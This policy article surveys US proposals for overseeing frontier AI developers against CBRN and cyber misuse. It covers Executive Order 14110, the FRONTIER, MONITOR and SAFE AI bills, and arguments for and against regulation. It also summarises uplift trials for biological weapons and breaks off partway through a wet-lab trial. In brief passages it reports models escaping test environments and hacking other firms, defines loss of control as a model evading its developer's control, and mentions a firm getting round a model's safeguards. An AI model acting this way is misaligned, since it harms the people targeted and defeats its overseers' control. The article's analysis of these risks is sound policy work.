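# Oversight of frontier AI developers to prevent misuse by hostile states and terrorists

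## What oversight of frontier AI developers means

Oversight of frontier AI developers means the legal duties and government powers that apply to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the argument for it concerns national security. Since 2023, lawmakers, officials and researchers have warned that such models could help a hostile government or a terrorist group make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into the computer systems that run power grids, banks and hospitals. The companies run their own tests for these dangers. The dispute is mostly about how far a public authority should check those tests, and whether it should be able to keep a model off the market.

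Most of the proposals are American because most of the leading developers are. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that settles how to oversee these developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

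A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry without being built specifically for any of those tasks. This breadth also creates a security problem, because much of the knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine or repair a network is also useful to someone who wants to do harm.

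A developer trains such a model by having computers work through an enormous body of text and other data, slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers at each step to improve its predictions. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or retrain it. A fairly small amount of retraining may be enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Most of the leading American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them.

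Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The order's first compute threshold, above which its reporting rules applied, was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold in nearly twelve days, though in practice it would take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, the order set a much lower threshold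 of 10^23 operations, which the same cluster could reach in about 17 minutes at top speed.

Each law or bill defines "frontier" differently. Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and either performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities. This was sensible if the worry is theft or retraining, since a thief would not have to keep the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, has a simpler test. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many uses)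 trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. A frontier developer is any business that has trained such a model or begun to.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a federal draft that would have required audits twice a year, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the developers the audits would cover. Meta also trains large general-purpose models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have published the weights of many of theirs. American rules can bind American companies fairly directly but have much less force over Chinese ones, which limits what any of these proposals can achieve alone.

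### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. For example, a terrorist might ask a model for help with a pathogen and get it, in which case the model has done what its user wanted. Loss of control occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and users. For example, a model might break into a company's network while working on an unrelated task, without anyone asking it to.

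Recent bills put misuse and loss of control under one heading. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This includes misuse, where the model helps someone with a CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapon or a cyber weapon. It also includes cases, mostly of loss of control, where the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

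Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can vet its customers, train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model's weights. Nearly all of these measures are designed for a dangerous person outside the company and a model that behaves as its developer intended. Loss of control can happen inside the company before any release, so a rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale may come too late. Some measures, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights, help with both problems.

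The evidence also differs, though political arguments tend to mix the different kinds. In her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argues for a new oversight bill by pointing to companies whose "own models break out of test environments" and hack other firms. Those incidents are real and a fair reason for concern, but no hostile state or terrorist was behind them, so they provide little evidence of how much a model would help one.

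### The weapons and the attackers

The dangers usually listed present different obstacles to an attacker. A biological weapon uses a living agent or a toxin. A contagious agent can spread far beyond the place of release, which is probably why Executive Order 14110 gave biological weapons particular attention among the CBRN threats. A chemical weapon harms the people it reaches, so mass casualties generally require a large quantity or a crowded place. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and no AI model can supply. A cyberattack requires no physical material. It consists of software and commands, so a model can carry out part of it, whereas with a physical weapon a model can mostly only advise.

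In April 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight aimed solely at extreme risks of this kind. The announcement from Sen. Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, named three kinds of attacker: foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors".

A hostile state usually has the most skill and money. It may already employ weapons scientists and professional hackers, and it can steal a model's weights or pay for a model of its own. Its aims tend to be strategic (spying, sabotage, an advantage in war), and the prospect of retaliation restrains it somewhat. AI is likely to be useful to it for working faster or attacking more targets at once.

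Terrorist groups vary, but most have less money and fewer specialists than states, and must constantly hide. Some want mass casualties and fear retaliation much less than governments do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had ample funds and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. An AI model that gave expert advice and answered repeated questions might help a group like that.

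A lone attacker has little money, nobody to share the work and often no relevant training. Some do have training. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. AI could give untrained people the largest relative gain, but they also start furthest from success.

Baseline risk is what an attacker could already do without the model, using textbooks, search engines and colleagues. Uplift is how much more the attacker can do with it. The FRONTIER Act includes the baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk by counting only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available". Executive Order 14110 treated attackers' skill differently depending on the danger. Its CBRN example covered models that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts. Its cyber example covered models that could find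 and exploit software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets, and did not mention the attacker's skill. So a model that only made expert hackers more productive could fit the cyber example, but one that only helped expert weapons scientists would not obviously fit the CBRN example.

The type of attacker also affects which safeguards are worthwhile. Identity checks on customers may well stop a lone attacker, but a state can get round them by using a front company.

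### Forms of oversight

The main forms of oversight can be ranked roughly from weak to strong by how much control over decisions about a model they shift from the developer to a public authority.

1. A published safety plan is a public document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. California requires its leading AI companies to publish safety documents, as TechBriefly (2025) reported, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply.
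2. Under a reporting duty, a developer must give a government body certain facts, such as its training plans, its test results or news of an accident. The public may never see these reports, but officials can learn things that a company would leave out of a published plan.
3. In an outside audit, an independent firm examines a developer's records to see whether it does what its plan promises. The July FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence, to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.
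4. In a government test, officials examine the model themselves, and in the United States this is the work of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. A test before release is a pre-deployment review, and unless some other power backs it up, the developer may release the model whatever the officials find.
5. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026, would create such a system, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
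6. An emergency shutdown power lets an official order a developer to stop training, releasing or even privately using a model that poses an immediate danger. Under the July FRONTIER Act a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding of danger.
7. A ban forbids a kind of model or a kind of development outright, and a good test result does not get a developer around it. Hashim and colleagues read the draft SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, because the agency could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and insist on human oversight.

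The order is debatable near the top. Licensing affects every model it covers, while an emergency power might go unused for years, so a developer could reasonably prefer the emergency power. Bills also combine several forms. Hashim and colleagues judge the revised FRONTIER Act to be the least prescriptive of the three bills now under consideration, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Yet it too would let the government block a dangerous model.

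A measure's strength is separate from its legal force. A company may take a test because it agreed to, because the president pressed it to or because a statute requires it. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law on such audits. Some measures fall outside the list because they concern who can obtain a model or the computers to train one. For instance, a know-your-customer rule requires a seller to identify and vet buyers and to report suspicious ones.

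Executive Order 14110 is a good example of oversight that requires extensive reporting but leaves the release decision to the company. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to, had to report on their training activities and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. Owners of large computing clusters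 had to disclose their location and total power. Companies did not have to pass a test or wait for permission. Because the duty rested on a presidential order, the next president could revoke it by signing another.

### From the 2023 order to the bills of December 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The four senators published their framework in April 2024, and a bill that grew out of it, S. 5616, followed in December but lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in 2026. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on AI security, shortly before the release of a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI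 Goes Federal*. The draft's two sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). There are now three rival frontier bills. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, is still a discussion draft. None has passed either chamber, and any that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

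## Stating the case for new law and testing it

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King (2024) made a fairly full argument for new federal law in the letter that presented their April framework. In December, with Senator Maggie Hassan, they put a shorter version into section 2 of S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The argument has six premises once the steps the senators skipped are filled in.

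1. Advanced models could make mass harm easier. This is an empirical forecast, and S. 5616 puts it cautiously: terrorists or hostile governments "could one day" use such models to cause widespread harm. The letter concedes that a dedicated person can already find much of the information online. Its worry is that a model gathers this knowledge in one tool that non-experts can question in plain language.
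2. Hostile states or terrorists will seek to use them. This is also empirical, though it concerns intentions, which outsiders can rarely check. The senators relied on official warnings, including one from the then FBI director, Christopher Wray.
3. Most of the harm falls on outsiders, so developers protect too little. Neither the letter nor the bill states this, but without it there is little reason to make protection compulsory. What developers actually do is an empirical matter. How much protection is enough is a judgement.
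4. Existing law does not reach the problem. This is a legal claim that lawyers can mostly check. The finding in S. 5616 is that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond".
5. The developer is a practical place to act. This is a judgement about policy, but it depends on facts, such as whether an attacker whom one developer turns away can easily go elsewhere.
6. The gain exceeds the cost. This is a judgement too, because it means weighing lives against delayed benefits and greater state power. The sponsors of S. 5616 acknowledged the cost side by adding that American industry should keep its lead and that new rules should not shut out new companies.

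A critic can accept that the danger is grave and still oppose a new law. The critic may think that developers' voluntary testing is enough, that officials need only enforce existing law, or that the effort should go into screening DNA orders or repairing software instead of regulating developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes roughly the last position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks that strictly preventing wide access to capable models would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

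The findings in S. 5616 are weak evidence. One lists eight agencies, commissions and groups of officials that have warned about AI and weapons, which shows that the concern is widespread but does not measure the danger. Another cites a Senate hearing of September 2023, where the witnesses disagreed. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation, wrote in his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), that existing models could already assist non-state actors with biological attacks, and he proposed an independent assessment before release. When Senator Hassan asked him about the risk, he answered that researchers were still working out its size and that RAND had not finished its own experiment. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), also contains doubts that the bill's findings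 leave out. Dewey Murdick, who then led a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought the information barrier to biological weapons was already extremely low, so other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably deserved higher priority.

### How the argument changes with the attacker

A hostile state already has experts, and one that can afford a large scientific staff has little need for an AI model to explain microbiology. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same hearing that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed roughly 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. Officials at the time thought a smaller programme would not work.

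Besides speed and scale, a state could gain technology it cannot yet build. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, worried about new cyber and biological weapons that lack reliable defences. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told senators that the most likely source was a model an adversary had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. This version of the argument supports guarding model weights and chips much more than it supports training models to refuse dangerous questions, since a state that holds the weights can remove the refusals.

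A terrorist group may lack the necessary knowledge. Allen's example was Aum Shinrikyo, whose failed biological programme still completed many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists. He argued that technologies which once needed a government's budget keep getting cheaper and simpler. Alstott singled out contagious diseases because, in his view, information had been the last barrier to causing a pandemic. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb, by contrast, must still obtain the material. A modest amount of expert help could matter a great deal if Alstott is right, but would change little if Murdick is right. Uplift studies try to settle this by experiment.

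How practical it is to act on the developer also depends on the attacker. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so it depends on what others sell or publish, while a large state can train its own. Political statements often treat the two as one threat, as in the senators' phrase "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes". That threat then seems to combine a state's skill with a terrorist's indifference to retaliation, though few real attackers have both.

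### Whether developers and existing law already do enough

The claim that developers spend too little on protection rests on a standard idea in economics. A company pays for the harm it causes through lost sales, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but it cannot lose more than it is worth. A pandemic or a long failure of the power grid could cost far more, and nearly all the victims would be strangers to the company. Some safeguards that would benefit society are therefore not worth buying for the company's owners.

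Developers do have other motives. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) that most major developers have joined government testing voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to the general public (Lyons, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, 2026). That restraint was costly and counts against the view that developers are simply careless. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money and a rival was about to overtake it. Sexton also notes in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time.

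Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) goes further and treats the testing agreements as a sign that the industry no longer trusts developers' discretion. That reads too much into the agreements, because a company might sign to please the government or to head off a law. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* is more explicit and calls for decisions about frontier risks to be made through representative government, "not by private companies acting alone".

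It is harder to say now than in 2024 whether existing law covers the problem. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the Senate that the companies driving AI were often outside the government's national security frameworks. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in a Lawfare interview in May 2026 that the executive branch lacked clear authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. Yet on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive against Fable 5, another Anthropic model, in effect suspending access worldwide. According to Sexton, officials acted after another company found a way round the model's safeguards, did not systematically compare it with rival models, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

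Officials can now use existing law to stop a model. The better-supported argument for new law is that no federal statute gives them a regular procedure for doing so, with a known standard and equal treatment for each company.

### Punishing the user and not the toolmaker

One objection to regulating developers is that the law should instead punish whoever does the harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in early 2024 that policy should focus on what AI systems do in the world rather than how they are built, and that existing agencies should get more money for criminal enforcement where they need it. He objected to treating new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Castro compares models to publications. American law punishes fraud and defamation after the fact but does not generally require publishers to seek permission first.

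Besides the practical point, there is a moral one, which Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A restriction on release falls on a company that built a useful tool, and on the public that would have used it, in order to stop a small number of other people.

Supporters of new law reply that punishment works badly against these attackers. Someone who expects to die in the attack does not fear prison, an American court cannot jail a foreign intelligence service, and no defendant could compensate the victims of a pandemic. For the same reason, the law already controls who may obtain anthrax instead of waiting for someone to misuse it. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) add that rules on how AI is used, and even rules on individual models, may miss the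 most worrying frontier risks. The researchers would instead regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

The reply is persuasive for mass-casualty attacks but much less so for fraud, bad advice or discrimination, where the victims can sue and the police can often find the culprit. Thierer's position leaves room for this distinction. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it as allowing experiment unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". In later House testimony, Thierer (2025) accepted that CAISI and its parent agency should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. He therefore disagrees with the senators mostly about how concrete the threat is and whether a company should need approval in advance.

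### Defending downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that safeguards work better at later stages of an attack than in the model itself. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker may ask a model only for a persuasive email, and the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests to stop fraudsters would make the model useless to honest customers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email.

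They extend the idea to weapons. They would strengthen checks on purchases of materials and orders for synthetic DNA to prevent biological attacks, and find and repair software flaws faster to prevent cyberattacks. Defenders can use AI for both. A rule that kept capable models from everyone could therefore leave hospitals and software maintainers without help, while a determined adversary trained its own model.

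In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have been costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that adversaries can match frontier models within months. A defence that depends on withholding the model would then fail everywhere at once, whereas many separate defences would not all fail together.

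The phishing example is a good one, but it applies better to some dangers than to others. Almost every office worker has an innocent reason to want a persuasive email, but very few people have an innocent reason to want help making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can restrict that help while inconveniencing far fewer customers. Derek Thompson, the journalist to whom the 2026 essay responds, sees a more general difficulty, which is that models can develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee. Nobody can prepare downstream defences against an ability that nobody knows about, which is an argument for testing models early.

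The two approaches also work together. Alstott proposed identity checks and screening for DNA suppliers alongside oversight of frontier developers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access might help in the short run. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger, and admit that the US government has so far done little to protect them. How much a few extra months would help defenders depends on the attack. A software company can often repair a flaw in that time, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

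Their objection weakens the premise about where to act, because it shows that oversight of developers cannot be the main defence for long. But oversight could still help in the meantime. Against a contagious disease, where downstream checks are patchy and failure could be irreversible, several partial defences seem better than one.

### Incumbents and state power

A further objection is that the costs of oversight favor large companies, which can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. Thierer's 2025 testimony quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", and some leading developers have asked for federal rules. OpenAI's support is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it may reflect real concern, a wish for one federal standard in place of many state ones, or the hope that rules will burden its rivals.

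The sponsors respond by exempting small firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only the handful of companies that spend heavily on AI research and build the most powerful models. The exemption largely deals with the burden on start-ups, but it does less for a challenger that grows large enough to be covered and must then build a compliance department when its established rivals already have one.

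The worry about state power is more serious. Castro argues that requiring government permission to release a model makes technical decisions political, and that such a power would have given the government strong leverage over Anthropic in its recent dispute with the Department of War. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points to China, where regulators turned a light registration duty into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. There are American precedents for overreach too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

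Both sides cite the events of 2026. Commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) complains that nobody outside government knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes companies having to meet secret standards under discretionary executive power. Sexton concludes from much the same facts that the government already has a veto, so a statute would bring it under rules.

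Sexton's argument is stronger, provided the statute really limits officials. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves count bypassing normal lawmaking as one mark of an excessive intervention, and that criticism applies to an improvised order but not to a statute. S. 5616 limited the required tests to CBRN and cyber risks and made officials explain a refusal. However, it sent appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, whose own department had made the decision, so they offered weak protection against a politically motivated refusal.

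### A break-even example

The remaining premise is that the gain exceeds the cost. Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted attack well enough to calculate the gain directly, but a break-even calculation shows how much a law would have to reduce that probability for the gain to equal the cost. The figures that follow are illustrative, not forecasts.

Suppose oversight costs $200 million a year. For comparison, S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its new office, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which has about $15 million. The rest of the $200 million would cover some of the companies' own costs. Suppose also that the attack would kill 100,000 people.

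American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. At that value, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1.42 trillion.

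The required reduction in annual probability is the yearly cost divided by the loss:

$200 million ÷ $1.42 trillion ≈ 0.00014, or about 1 in 7,100.

If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, the law would have to prevent about one in seven attacks to justify its cost. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, even preventing every attack would not by itself justify the cost.

These sums leave out the benefits people lose while a model waits for release. S. 5616 allowed 90 days for a review. If the models delayed in a given year would have brought their users an extra $40 billion annually, a 90-day wait would cost those users about $10 billion, fifty times the assumed cost of running the system.

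| Yearly cost of delay | Total yearly cost | Required cut in annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 billion | 0.014 percentage points (1 in 7,100) |
| $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.085 percentage points (about 1 in 1,180) |
| $10 billion | $10.2 billion | 0.72 percentage points (about 1 in 140) |
| $100 billion | $100.2 billion | 7.1 percentage points (about 1 in 14) |

Delay can also cause deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first of them, propranolol, three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. If slower AI delayed medical advances and this caused 1,000 deaths a year, the law would need to cut the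 annual probability of the attack by one percentage point just to offset those deaths, whatever value one puts on a life.

Delay thus affects the result far more than the overseer's budget does. A duty to guard model weights or publish test results need not delay a release, so it requires little justification. Requiring approval before release needs much more, unless the review runs alongside the company's own testing. The sponsors of S. 5616 seem to have recognised this problem. Their April framework would have required a licence for every frontier model, whereas the December bill let officials prohibit a model after review, and Senator Maggie Hassan's office said the bill contained a presumption of approval.

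The example also ignores smaller attacks that the law might prevent and any time that a delay gives defenders to repair their systems, both of which would make the law easier to justify. It counts only attacks that the law prevents, so there is no gain if an attacker switches to a foreign or open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policy built on guessed probabilities of catastrophe, and *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter, 2024) notes deep ambiguity about what harms AI might cause at all. The cost of delay is also a guess, since nobody can observe what a model would have achieved in the three months it spent under review.

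## Judging how much AI helps with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Researchers cannot observe the probability of an AI-assisted attack, so they measure uplift. They give the same task to two similar groups of people, one with access to a model and one without, and compare the results. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the uplift is twofold, or ten percentage points. Both figures are useful because a rise from one in a million to two in a million is also twofold.

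How much an AI model appears to help depends on which tools the comparison group may use. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill of December 2024, would have required officials to set a baseline risk, defined as a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model", and to design a test of whether a new model raised the risk above that level. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so help from a smaller model would have counted as part of the baseline. As smaller models improved, a frontier model's measured uplift would have fallen even though the model was no safer. Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Most trials give the comparison group internet access but no AI.

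### Early studies of attack planning

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI published trials in which people wrote plans but did no laboratory work. For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people plan a biological attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it. The models often refused to help, so the trial partly measured their safeguards.

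OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, giving the biologists a research version that refused less. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so these results are out of date, but later evidence also suggests that experts gain more.

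### Tests of laboratory knowledge

Testing the model alone is much cheaper. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems, such as why an experiment failed. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), a document on testing published with a new model.

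Regulators can no longer learn much from the test. In May 2025 Anthropic already considered it saturated, because even one of its older models had beaten the expert average. Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge but not the ability to carry out an attack.

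In newer tests, models do some of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one check in a real laboratory, o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2025 that models with search and coding tools could increasingly design feasible laboratory procedures. Robots can replace some manual skill, though an attacker would still need access to one.

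Models may be capable of more than beginners can get out of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, all new to biology, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without a model and 17% with one. Those rounded figures imply a ratio nearer 3.4, but either way the assisted novices got most answers wrong. They often did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that many did not know what to ask or when to trust the answer.

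### Developers' trials and the safeguards that followed

The most consequential developer trial so far accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, an uplift of 2.53 times, but every participant made at least one critical error.

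The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company felt unable to rule out danger. A fivefold uplift was impossible in this comparison, because the comparison group scored 25% and even perfect plans would score only four times as much. The groups were also very small, and the researchers acknowledged that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence.

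Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards, including measures to prevent help with CBRN weapons, and later described this as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Few developers were producing comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a trial involving human participants.

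By 2026 Anthropic was testing people with much more training. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it asked people with biology doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. None produced a plan free of critical shortcomings, while specialists in the field consistently produced largely feasible ones. In a separate trial, participants wrote a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of the still older Opus 4.5, according to an outside summary of the system card headed *Section 2*. No participant wrote a complete procedure. Users of Opus 4.6 did worse than users of its predecessor, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

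In June Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with new kinds of weapon. The September tests of Mythos 5.1 included a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Anthropic reported that graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, although the specialists did notice technical problems that the model had missed. In other tests the model guessed at quantities and made errors of scale, and users without the right background tended to carry these mistakes forward.

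These findings suggest that AI helps people who already have some expertise. A state programme or a well-staffed terrorist group could use a model to cover fields where it lacks a specialist, and would be better able than a lone beginner to catch the model's errors.

### The wet-lab trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials. The trial randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations.

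Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using a harmless virus, they tried five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to choose. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure before participants began.

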